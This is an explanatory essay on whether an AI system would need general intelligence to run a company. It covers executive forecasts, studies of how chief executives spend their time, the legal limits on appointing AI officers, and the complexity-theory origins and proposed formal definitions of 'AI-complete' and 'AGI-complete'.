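# Whether AI must reach general intelligence before it can run a company, and what "AGI-complete" means

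## The question and the work it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly the full breadth of human cognitive ability. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but the idea matters a good deal in arguments about which jobs software will take over, and in what order. One of these arguments is about whether AI must reach AGI before it can run a company. Some people call a chief executive's work "AGI-complete" because they think it needs judgement so broad that only an AGI could supply it. Others think a collection of more limited tools would be enough, perhaps well before anyone builds an AGI. The work in dispute is executive-level management, which means setting a firm's direction, allocating its money and people, and answering for the result over years.

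Colvin (2023), in *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite*, reported that Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, believed a world-class AI chief executive would require AGI. Korinek expected machines to be able to do everything that chief executives do in the long run, but he left open how long that would take.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, seems to expect a different order. He told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work is "maybe one of the easier things" for an AI to do one day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Google’s Sundar Pichai says the job of CEO is one of the*, noted that Pichai did not say which functions he had in mind.

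Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the boldest statements. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, transcribed in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He added that an AI running OpenAI much better than he does is something that "clearly will happen someday". In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, himself included, and that early versions of such a system might be only a couple of years away.

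These statements conflict less than they appear to. A superintelligence is usually understood to be an AGI and more, so Altman's New Delhi claim is compatible with Korinek's. Retellings can easily lose the condition that the AI be a superintelligence. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Altman's sentence about superintelligence in full, but its headline mentions only AI. Pichai's remark is in tension with Korinek's claim. If the job is among the easier things, a system could master it while still failing at harder ones, and such a system would lack the breadth that "general" implies. But Pichai hedged the remark twice and did not explain what the job is easier than. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, has gone further than Pichai and called most of the job automatable.

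Other executives are similarly divided. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the payments firm Klarna, has written that AI can already do every job in his company, including his own, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, answered "absolutely not" when an interviewer asked in 2024 whether AI could take his. Quiroz-Gutierrez also cited a survey of 500 chief executives by the online learning platform edX, in which 49% thought that AI should automate most or all of their functions. That result reflects what the executives want rather than what AI can do, and it combines "most" with "all", which need to be kept separate for the present question.

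The heads of AI companies sell the technology they make predictions about, so a forecast that AI will run firms also advertises their products. Their forecasts also change with their circumstances. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, described Altman and the head of Anthropic softening their predictions about lost jobs as both companies approached a stock-market listing. Altman said that he had been wrong about white-collar work. But Huang, who sells the chips the systems run on, gave the most dismissive answer, so commercial interest does not push every speaker the same way. None of these remarks includes an analysis of the job, and they are best read as statements of what people in the industry expect.

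A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write, answer questions and produce computer code. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a payment account, to reach a goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A narrow system is software that does well on a limited set of tasks but cannot learn tasks far outside that set.

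### What executives do

Rankings of occupations by their exposure to AI are of little use in answering the question. Colvin compared two of them. Before the launch of ChatGPT, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development surveyed experts on how easily machines could take over 48 kinds of job. "Top executives" came 47th, and only religious workers looked safer. Soon after the launch, researchers at Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and New York University assessed more than 800 occupations and placed chief executives among the 12% that the new technology was most likely to change significantly or eliminate. The job had hardly changed between the two studies, but the experts' view of the technology had. The second study also grouped change with elimination, so its ranking doesn't distinguish executives who would get a better assistant from those who would lose their jobs.

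Management scholars have recorded how executives spend their days. For *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), Henry Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a week each. They headed a consulting firm, a technology company, a maker of consumer goods, a hospital and a school system. They did not fit the popular picture of an executive who sits and thinks about strategy. Talking took up 78% of their working time. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. Mintzberg logged 890 pieces of mail and 368 conversations, and only one of those conversations was general planning with no specific issue behind it.

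Mintzberg drew ten roles from these records, and textbooks still use them. The figurehead represents the organisation at ceremonies, the leader hires and motivates staff, and the liaison keeps up contacts outside the firm. The monitor gathers information, the disseminator passes it to those inside who need it, and the spokesman speaks to those outside. The other four roles concern decisions: the entrepreneur starts changes, the disturbance handler deals with problems, the resource allocator decides who gets money and time, and the negotiator makes deals. The list is useful here because the roles would make very different demands on a machine. Monitoring is close to what language models already do when they summarise reports, whereas serving as a figurehead depends mostly on who the manager is. Mintzberg thought the roles formed a whole and that dropping one would damage the rest, though five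 weeks of observation cannot really establish that.

*How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), by Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School, tracked 27 chief executives around the clock for 13 weeks. Their companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. Executive assistants coded the executives' time in 15-minute blocks, nearly 60,000 hours in all. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings, of which they had about 37 a week. They spent 25% of their working time on people and relationships, 21% on strategy and 3% on customers, a figure that dismayed some of them. They spent about 36% of their time reacting to events as they came up. The sample included only heads of large firms who had agreed to take part, and the study did not measure which of their hours mattered.

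Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and Raffaella Sadun tried to close that gap in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020). They studied 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The median firm had about 300 employees. Interviewers telephoned each executive or the executive's assistant through one working week and recorded 42,233 activities in total, noting the type and length of each, who took part, and whether it was planned. The executives spent about 70% of their time dealing with other people. The economists then used an algorithm from statistical text analysis, which looks for combinations of features that tend to occur together, to place each executive on a scale between two patterns of behaviour. "Managers" visit plants and hold one-to-one meetings with people in production or supply, while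 "leaders" meet with senior colleagues from several functions at once.

Firms whose chief executives were one standard deviation closer to the leader end had about 7% higher sales, after controlling for labour, capital and other firm characteristics. That could mean only that better firms hire leaders, so the economists looked at what happened when firms changed chief executives. Productivity rose after a leader arrived, but the difference took three years to appear. The economists' model attributes the gap to mismatches, in which firms that needed a leader had a manager, and does not treat the leader style as better everywhere. An AI system with one good management style would have the same problem, and would need to recognise which kind of firm it was in.

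The diaries show that most of the work is done through other people. The shares of 78%, 72% and 70% come from samples nearly half a century apart and are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each study counted a little differently. The figures don't show why the talking is necessary. Some of it only passes on information. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, remembers meetings that could fill 12 hours a day, five days a week. In Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing ‘a couple*, he calls the effort of collecting updates and keeping projects on track a "coordination tax", and he expects AI to reduce it. An AI system that can read every document in the firm may not need any substitute for those meetings.

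The rest of the talking is meant to win people's support. David Wilkins, a Harvard Law School professor whom Colvin interviewed, thinks a leader has to reach the right decision and also make people feel good about it and want to follow it. He doubts that people would feel a machine had heard or valued them. If he is right, a firm with an AI chief executive could get better decisions but carry them out less well. Time diaries don't show how much of the talking serves this purpose, which matters a great deal to the argument. Much of the disagreement about AI chief executives is about what happens in those meetings.

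Competition hardly appears in the diaries, because no one schedules it, but it changes what doing the job well means. A firm's results depend on how its rivals respond. If the firm cuts a price, a competitor may match the cut within the week or poach its best salesman instead. A method that beats the market also stops doing so once every firm can buy it. An AI system that decides as well as today's good executives might therefore bring a firm high profits while no rival has it, and ordinary profits once all of them have a copy, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

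The effects of a chief executive's decisions are also slow to appear. If a change of chief executive takes three years to affect productivity, someone who holds the post for six years sees the full effect of little beyond the decisions made in the first three. By then, much else will have happened that the executive did not cause. This makes the work hard for both humans and machines to learn from experience, and it makes claims of success hard to check. Running a business for a month provides evidence of how well an AI system handles stock control and correspondence, but almost no evidence of how well it sets the company's direction.

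### Task, job and office

People who argue about whether AI can "do a chief executive's work" often mean different things by the phrase. At a firm that makes garden furniture, raising the price of a bench by 5% is a task, meaning a single piece of work with a beginning and an end. A language model with the sales history, the costs and the competitors' prices can propose a figure, and within a few weeks the firm can see what happened to its orders.

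Running the same firm for a year is a job, which means all the work involved, including work that nobody listed beforehand. Somebody has to notice that the problem is the price, not the bench. The sales director may resist the change, a large retailer may threaten to drop the range, and the sawmill may go bankrupt in May. A system could do well on every task listed in January and still fail at the job if the decisive work was not on the list.

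Signing the annual accounts is different again. It takes a second, but it carries weight because the signer has a legal position with duties, and a court can hold that person liable if the figures are false.

Colvin explained why it matters economically whether AI can do part of a job or all of it. If AI can do much of a finance chief's work, the finance chief becomes more productive and more valuable, and economists say that the technology complements the worker. If it can do all of the work, it replaces the worker. In its effect on the worker, covering nearly all of a job is therefore much closer to covering half of it than to covering the whole. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman spoke of an AI chief executive. Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, such as the finance department, but Altman replied that he meant the whole thing. Altman thought that AI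 would run 85% of some sizeable division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years", and he gave no date for the rest. Huang accepted that AI might do some parts of a job a thousand times better than a person, but denied that it could do the job.

The distinction between job and office also explains an apparent change in Altman's view. In July 2026 he said on another podcast that people do not want an AI chief executive, and The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* presented this as a reversal. But the reason he gave, as quoted in Infobae's *El dilema de la IA sin rostro* (2026), concerned the office. He said the world wants to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and whom to hold to account for the bad ones. According to Infobae, he did not rule out that an AI chief executive would soon be technically possible. He did mention one limit that concerns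 the job, which is that he finds problems and builds trust through daily conversations with employees and users, and he thinks AI cannot yet replicate these. He had already separated the job from the office in the interview with Cowen, where he imagined staying on as the public face while the AI system made the decisions.

Later in 2026, after a security incident involving an OpenAI model, Altman went further. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, strongly disagreed with the idea of gradually handing control to AI. This too is a view about what people should permit, and someone can hold it while believing that the systems are fully capable.

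In The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra, two scholars of organisation in Sweden, criticise the arrangement in which a company has a human face but an algorithm runs it. They compare it to a reversed Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. They grant that an AI system might do better than a human if the role were only to maximise efficiency and growth, but they object that people expect empathy and ethical judgement from a leader, which a machine can imitate but never have. Whether imitation would be enough to run the firm is a separate question, and they find it plausible that an AI chief executive could convince its staff that it cares. They also mention the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft and the Polish drinks company Dictador, both of which gave the title of chief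 executive to a humanoid bot. Butler and Spoelstra suspect that these were publicity stunts, in which case the firms gave the title to machines that could not do the job.

The law reserves certain offices for people. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, which rules out software and other companies. The position of chief executive is less protected. Charles Elson, a specialist in corporate governance, told Colvin that the law places a corporation's affairs under the direction of its board and does not require it to have a chief executive. For companies with publicly traded shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the principal executive and financial officers, or persons who perform similar functions, to certify each annual report. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false one risks up to 20 years in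 prison. The act does not explicitly ban AI signatories, but it is hard to see how a prison sentence could apply to software, and Colvin concluded that regulators would in effect decide whether AI can displace these officers.

These rules restrict whether an AI system can be appointed but don't affect its ability to manage. Delaware's rule would keep a system off the board even if it could run a furniture company superbly, and repealing the rule would not make any system better at running one. However, suppliers and banks deal with a chief executive partly because that person can bind the firm, so a manager without recognised authority is at a disadvantage in the job itself. A trial of ability can avoid this problem if a human signs whatever the system decides and adds no judgement of their own. The second condition is harder to meet in practice, because a director who signs a document has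 a duty to think about its contents.

### Whose job, and how well

The answer also depends on the firm. The owner of a corner shop orders stock, sets prices, keeps the books and perhaps manages two assistants. The head of a multinational spends the week with division heads, investors and governments, and may go a year without setting a price. A shop with steady customers might get through a month on a fixed rule that reorders each product when stock runs low, which takes no general intelligence. Evidence from very small businesses is therefore a poor guide to the companies in Porter and Nohria's sample. Equally, a system that could not answer questions from a parliamentary committee might still run a shop well.

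How well the system must do the work is a separate choice. Korinek's reported claim was about a world-class chief executive, and Altman's claim in New Delhi was about doing better than any executive of a major company. Pichai named no level. Nearly every human would fail a standard set at the level of the very best executives, so failing it would not show that a system lacked general intelligence. A standard set at the level of the median executive is much easier to meet, because many firms are poorly or only adequately run. People who say that AI needs AGI to match the best executives may therefore not disagree with people who say that it can match the average one without AGI.

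How much help the system gets also matters. Cowen expected two or three people with AI systems to be running billion-dollar companies within about two and a half years. Altman agreed, though he thought the AI would be capable of its part sooner and that society might take much longer to get comfortable with it. But if those two or three people chose the product and decided when to abandon it, they would still be doing the part of the work that is in dispute.

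The claim that running a company requires AGI is easy to refute if the standard for running one is low enough, but if the standard is high enough, no evidence likely to emerge would refute it. A useful standard falls between these and would require an AI system to run a firm with employees and competitors for several years, with results about as good as the median chief executive of such a firm would get. Humans would provide signatures but leave the decisions to the system.

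## What "AGI-complete" means

The word "complete" in "AGI-complete" comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Complexity theorists call a problem complete when they have proved two separate facts about it. People who call a chief executive's work AGI-complete have no proof, and they often have only one of the two in mind.

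### NP-completeness

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem, n. If the number grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the calculation takes polynomial time, and theorists count it as fast. Exponential growth is much worse, as Šekrst (2020) shows in *AI-Completeness* with a program that takes 2ⁿ hours to run. It takes about 43 days when n is 10 and almost 120 years when n is 20.

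NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if nobody knows how to find one that quickly. Suppose a furniture maker has four crates weighing 200, 300, 500 and 600 kilograms and wants to know whether two vans can carry equal loads. If someone suggests putting the 300 and 500 kilogram crates in one van, you can confirm that each van carries 800 kilograms by adding the weights. With hundreds of crates the check is still quick, but no known method finds an equal split quickly for every set of weights.

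A reduction is a method for solving one problem by using a solver for another. The crate problem reduces to the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a set of items can reach a given total value without exceeding a given weight. To use a knapsack solver on the crates, the furniture maker gives each crate a value equal to its weight and sets both the weight limit and the target value at 800. Any selection that qualifies weighs exactly 800, so it fills one van and the remaining crates fill the other. This translation takes almost no work, so anyone with a fast knapsack solver also has a fast solver for the crate problem. The knapsack problem is therefore at least as hard as the crate problem, but this reduction doesn't show that the crate problem is as hard as the knapsack problem.

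A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as the knapsack problem does. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running, is NP-hard but not in NP, because no algorithm can solve it for every program. A fast solver for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast solver for every problem in NP, and this property made the idea attractive to people working on AI.

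NP-hardness describes how hard it is to solve every possible case of a problem exactly. Particular cases can still be easy, and an answer close to the best is often easy to find. Šekrst cites experiments in which people looked for short round trips through a set of points, an NP-complete problem in its yes-or-no form, and came close to the best known solutions. A manager needs only a good enough answer for one firm. Even if someone proved that management is hard in general, a simple system might still be able to run a particular company adequately.

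### From "AI-complete" to "AGI-complete"

Fanya Montalvo, an AI researcher, coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". Erik Mueller used the term in *Daydreaming and Computation*, his 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles. He called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and said that a solution to any one AI problem would solve all the others. Taken literally, that claim is far too strong, because chess was an AI problem and chess programs can only play chess.

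High-level decisions in institutions were also an early candidate for AI-completeness. Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* lists problems that researchers had conjectured to be AI-complete, including foreign policy, based on a 1988 conference paper by John Mallery.

The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, took up the term in 1991 for any problem whose solution requires human-level machine intelligence. Its examples were seeing and using language as well as a human does. The 2003 version of its *AI-complete* entry kept the definition and examples, and updated the year up to which all attempts had failed. According to the entry, these problems may look as if engineers could solve them piece by piece, but the attempts failed because of the amount of context the problems seem to need. People now make much the same argument about management. The definition covers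 only half of the analogy with NP-completeness, because it requires a solver to have human-level intelligence but doesn't require that such intelligence be enough.

Later definitions covered both halves. Stuart Shapiro, who edited the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992), held that solving any one of the main areas of AI was equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. LessWrong, an online forum with a reference section on AI, calls a problem "AI-complete or AI-hard" if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI. Anyone who uses this definition therefore claims both that AGI could solve the problem and that solving the problem would produce AGI. The definition also treats "complete" and "hard" as synonyms, although they mean different things in complexity theory.

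The term "AGI-hard" was in use by 2010, when Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz tried to define it in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*. As Yampolskiy summarises their framework, a problem is AGI-bound if solving it requires human-level intelligence, and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as every AGI-bound problem. If running a company requires AGI, the job is AGI-bound. It is also AGI-hard if whoever could do it could, with some translation, do everything else that requires AGI.

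Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard*, a 2022 essay for people who build AI products, explicitly ignores the difference between "hard" and "complete". It takes the term "AGI-hard" from an online exchange about self-driving cars and recommends it as a way to end debates, because a product that depends on solving an AGI-hard problem is science fiction until AGI exists. The essayist's friends suggested using theory of mind as the test, meaning the ability to work out what other people think and want. If they are right, an executive's job might be AGI-hard just because so much of it is meetings. But the essay gives no method for turning other problems into problems about theory of mind, and without one, calling a problem AGI-hard only means that it seems difficult.

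"AGI-complete" is a newer version of the term "AI-complete". The change helps a little because "AI" now covers many programs that nobody would call generally intelligent, but it does not make the term more exact.

### Attempts at a formal definition

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, thought the idea useful. But in *AI-completeness* (2007), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he wrote that no one had proved anything to be AI-complete. He offered a candidate from first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A sentence in this language is valid if it is true under every interpretation. McCarthy reasoned that a system that could decide validity, and could also find examples whenever a sentence claims that something exists, could solve any problem that people can state in the language.

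However, no algorithm can decide validity for every sentence. In *AI-completeness*, a reply on the same list, Shipman (2007) wrote that the candidate appeared to be AI-hard but would be AI-complete only if humans can compute things that computers cannot. If they can't, the problem is beyond people too, and so is not one that human-level intelligence can solve. Running a company could also be beyond human-level intelligence if the standard were high enough, such as beating every rival for thirty years.

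Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, built a model of computation that includes a person. The usual model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that works through a calculation one simple step at a time. Shahaf and Amir let the machine consult a human, whom they treat as an oracle, a black box that answers certain questions in a single operation. They then measure each method for solving a problem by how much work it requires from the human and how much from the machine. According to the University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, Amir's motive was that he thought researchers missed the underlying difficulty of problems that are easy for humans but hard for AI when they separated them into elements and solved each in isolation.

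*Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) explains the method with an example from Shahaf and Amir. A computer holds n items, each with a number attached. Items above some unknown threshold belong to one class and the rest to another, and a human can tell an item's class by looking at it. The computer alone can only guess the threshold, while the human alone would have to look at all n items. If they work together, the computer sorts the items by number and asks the human about the middle one. The answer determines the class of half the list, and the computer then asks about the middle of the other half, and so on. For 1,000 items, the human has to answer about ten questions.

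The same accounting applies to a conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden contestant and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Šekrst reports the figures Shahaf and Amir gave for the work done by a computer and the human oracle it relies on in a test of n sentences. If the human remembers the conversation, the work for each grows in proportion to n. If the computer has to resend the whole conversation each time, its work grows as n², and so does the human's if reading time is counted.

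This model measures how much human help a problem needs, but someone has to specify in advance which questions the human oracle can answer. Yampolskiy describes refinements in which the human takes time, makes mistakes with some probability or works better for a reward, but these still take the human's abilities as given. The model therefore leaves general intelligence undefined. It also fits management badly, because executives facing a difficult decision often begin by asking for more information, while an oracle, as Crouser and colleagues point out, must answer from the input it receives.

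Yampolskiy tried to define AI-complete problems using an imagined function, HumanBest, that can do whatever any human mind can do. An alternative, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. A problem is an AI problem if the human function can solve it. It is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every other AI problem converts into it in polynomial time. It is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, even if humans cannot solve it.

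Yampolskiy argued that the Turing test was the first problem to meet this definition of AI-completeness. Humans can pass the test, so it is an AI problem. Any other AI problem has a written input and a written output, so the judge can pose the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. He then used the Turing test to classify other problems. A program that answers questions as well as a human, with the earlier conversation as context, could pass the test, so question answering is AI-complete. Speech understanding is too, because ordinary text-to-speech software can turn written questions into spoken ones. Chess is not, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode every question the judge might ask.

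Yampolskiy classified computer programming as AI-hard but not AI-complete. It is AI-hard because someone with a perfect programming system could pass the Turing test by asking it for a program that replies to the judge as an average human would. But programming also includes assignments that no human was known to be able to complete, so it is not AI-complete. His example was writing a program that passes the Turing test.

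The argument about the Turing test has a gap. A contestant who answers a question about topology with "I have no idea" sounds human but has not solved the problem. The argument works only if the judge expects the best answer that any human could give, and then no individual human could pass, because nobody combines the knowledge of all mathematicians, lawyers and surgeons. With HumanAverage as the standard, ordinary people could pass, but the class of AI problems would shrink to what the average person gets right, which might not include running a large company. Yampolskiy offers both standards without settling which one sets the level of human intelligence.

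His definition also leaves open what counts as a correct answer for a task like management. In principle, a clerk could write down everything known about a furniture company as one string of text, and a system could return Tuesday's decisions as another. But no one has a rule for judging whether those decisions were right, and Wednesday's input depends on how customers and rivals respond to them. Šekrst, who reviewed these proposals, wrote that AI-completeness still had no complete mathematical formalisation.

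Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined hard AI problems more modestly in 2003, while designing CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Under their definition, some fraction of humans must be able to solve an AI problem, and the problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is difficult to find. A problem stops being hard in this sense once someone writes a program that solves it, as has since happened with CAPTCHAs. In everyday use, "AGI-complete" is probably closest to this definition. It means that informed people can't currently see how to automate the task, which is a weaker claim than the borrowed mathematical word "complete" suggests.

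### The hardness claim and the inclusion claim

"AGI-complete" has no settled formal definition, so it helps to split the claim that management is AGI-complete into two parts. The hardness claim is that any system that can run a company has general intelligence, so a narrow system that ran one well would refute it. The inclusion claim is that any system with general intelligence can run a company, so an AGI that could not run one would refute it. These correspond to NP-hardness and membership in NP, and management is AGI-complete only if both are true.

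Let tG be the date when an AGI first exists, and tM the date when an AI system that can manage a company first exists. If the hardness claim is true, the system that appears at tM has general intelligence, so tG ≤ tM. If the inclusion claim is true, the AGI that appears at tG can manage a company, so tM ≤ tG. If both claims are true, the two dates are the same.

| Claims that are true | Order of the dates | Meaning |
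|---|---|---|
| Hardness only | tG ≤ tM | AGI comes first, or both arrive together |
| Inclusion only | tM ≤ tG | Capable AI management comes first, or both arrive together |
| Both (management is AGI-complete) | tG = tM | Both arrive together |
| Neither | No fixed order | Either could come first |

Someone who expects AGI first and AI management some years later is predicting that tG < tM. In the years between, an AGI would exist that could not run a company, so the inclusion claim would be false. Management would then be harder than AGI rather than AGI-complete. Korinek's reported view, that a world-class AI chief executive would require AGI, commits him only to the hardness claim. Pichai's remark that the job may be among the easier ones for AI suggests that he would reject the hardness claim, though he was not discussing AGI. Altman's New Delhi speech was about a superintelligence and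 implies neither claim, since a superintelligence could run a company even if an ordinary AGI could not.

The order of arrival can disprove these claims but not prove them. If AGI came first, the hardness claim might still be false, because a narrow system capable of management might have been possible even though no one had built it.

The dates also refer to when an AI system gains an ability, which may be long before outsiders recognise it. A chief executive's effect on a firm is slow to appear, so if a system gained the ability to run a company on the day it became an AGI, its owners might still need several years of results to be sure. Observers would then see AGI first and capable management later, even though the two arrived together. A legal bar on appointing the system could lengthen the apparent gap.

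A more basic problem with the inclusion claim is that it appears to be false of people. Almost every adult has the kind of general intelligence that researchers hope to reproduce, yet few could take over a manufacturer with 300 employees tomorrow and run it as well as its present head. One way to defend the claim is to define AGI as mastery of everything that any human can do, as HumanBest does. This makes the claim true by definition, because some humans run companies well. The other way is to read "can" as "can learn to". A capable adult with the right training and enough years in junior posts might well learn to run the manufacturer, and an AGI might too.

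### The executive who delegates

The hardness claim needs a similar correction. Complexity theorists prove that a problem is hard by reduction, which here would mean a method for turning any other problem that requires intelligence into a management problem, so that a system able to manage could solve them all. A chief executive who runs the furniture company well may know no mathematics beyond her accounts. If someone asks her for a proof of a difficult theorem, she can set a budget and a deadline, hire a mathematician and deliver the proof three months later. She could get a translation from Finnish or a design for a bridge the same way, so every intellectual task seems to reduce to management.

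But the mathematician did the mathematics. If hired help counts, a web page that forwards questions and payments to freelance experts can also deliver a proof, and nobody would call the web page generally intelligent. A reduction is informative only when the translation between the two problems is easy. If the furniture maker had to find the equal split of the crates himself before he could fill in the numbers for the knapsack solver, the reduction would show nothing about the knapsack problem. Yampolskiy set a similar limit on his human function. A person with a computer can solve more problems than a person without one, so he allowed the computer only to convert inputs and outputs, for instance by playing a video file.

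If the same limit applies to the executive, she may have the theorem printed in larger type but may not hire anyone to prove it, so she fails. She is still a capable executive, so the ability to run a company does not include the ability to prove theorems, and the reduction fails. It also fails if the standard is lowered from the best humans to average ones. Seeing as well as a human was one of the original examples of an AI-complete problem, and a blind person can run a company.

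A defender of the reduction could reply that delegation also takes intelligence, because the executive has to tell a real mathematician from a crank and decide whether to trust the result in a subject she doesn't understand. This is true, and such judgments are a large part of what executives do. She can pay another mathematician to check the proof, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but she still has to judge whom to believe. She relies on references, past work and how people respond to questions. This is a demanding skill, but it is different from mathematical skill and would not enable her to find the proof herself.

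A fair test of an AI manager has to allow it staff who supply information and expert work, but the system itself must set the direction, divide up the money and decide whose advice to follow. Banning help would make no sense, because managers do most of their work through other people. But unlimited help would make running a company trivial, as it would proving a theorem. A very simple program could run a furniture company well by hiring a good chief executive and approving everything she proposed.

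With help limited in this way, the hardness claim can still be read in a weaker sense, that managing a company needs the same general ability to learn that lets people acquire such a wide range of skills. It cannot mean that a capable manager has mastered every intellectual task. The furniture executive can't prove the theorem, but she can learn enough about a new safety law, a strike or an unfamiliar competitor to act sensibly, even if no one prepared her for it. On this reading, a system that could not learn new kinds of task would eventually meet one it could not do, even with good staff. This is close to what Demasi and colleagues mean by AGI-bound, and it agrees with Šekrst, who describes strong AI as a human-like capacity to "understand or learn any intellectual task".

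On the weaker reading, the claim no longer has mathematical support, because no reduction shows that running a company requires a general ability to learn. An opponent can reply that the surprises in business fall into a limited number of kinds, which a well-equipped narrow system could handle. Only evidence about companies can settle whether they do.

The definition of AGI also affects which date comes first. If an AGI is a system with the general ability to learn, and it needs a time d to learn the job, the inclusion claim becomes tM ≤ tG + d instead of tM ≤ tG. AGI could then arrive up to d before capable AI management. Some of that delay may be hard to shorten, because the results of a firm's decisions take time to appear however fast the system is. The hardness claim is still tG ≤ tM. But if an AGI must already have mastered every task, a system with the general ability to learn could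 run a company before it qualified as an AGI, so capable management would come first even though the job required that ability.

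## How the answer depends on the definition of AGI

Whether AGI could exist before an AI system that can run a company depends partly on the definition of AGI. Some definitions list jobs, some list mental abilities, some measure how well a system learns, and some set out a series of levels. A few of these definitions are enough on their own to determine which would come first.

### Definitions by jobs

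OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Executives make up a tiny fraction of the workforce and do far less than half of all work, even when it is weighted by pay. A system could therefore meet the definition by outperforming people at accounting, programming, law and most other paid work, while still being a poor chief executive. In that case, AGI would arrive before AI that can run a company well. The opposite order is also possible, because a system might run companies well but be useless at nursing or plumbing.

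Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed a related standard in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). Under his "employment test", a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. If AGI requires 100% of those jobs, it includes executive jobs and cannot come before capable AI management, but a 95% threshold could leave executive jobs out.

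The definition that the Forecasting Research Institute used in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has no such gap, because it requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running a company is one of these, so an AGI of this kind could do the job better than about nine in ten chief executives. AI would probably become capable of management well before then, since the definition also covers whichever occupation is hardest for machines, and that may not be management. This conclusion holds for the median standard set out earlier, but not for Korinek's standard of a world-class chief executive. Such an executive is well above the 90th percentile, so an AGI of this kind might still fall short.

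In March 2026, the podcast host Lex Fridman described AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). This definition makes the ability to run a company part of what AGI means, so AI would reach both at the same time, at least for companies of that kind.

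Jensen Huang told Fridman that AGI was already here, but noted that Fridman had not required the company to stay worth a billion dollars. He was imagining an app that succeeds instantly and fades after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. His claim that AGI is here is consistent with his earlier denial that AI could take his job, because a company that is valuable for only a few months doesn't need anyone to set its direction over years.

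### Definitions by tests of cognition

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone also generates billions and is not generally intelligent. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human intelligence based on about a century of test results, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as an AGI.

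| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

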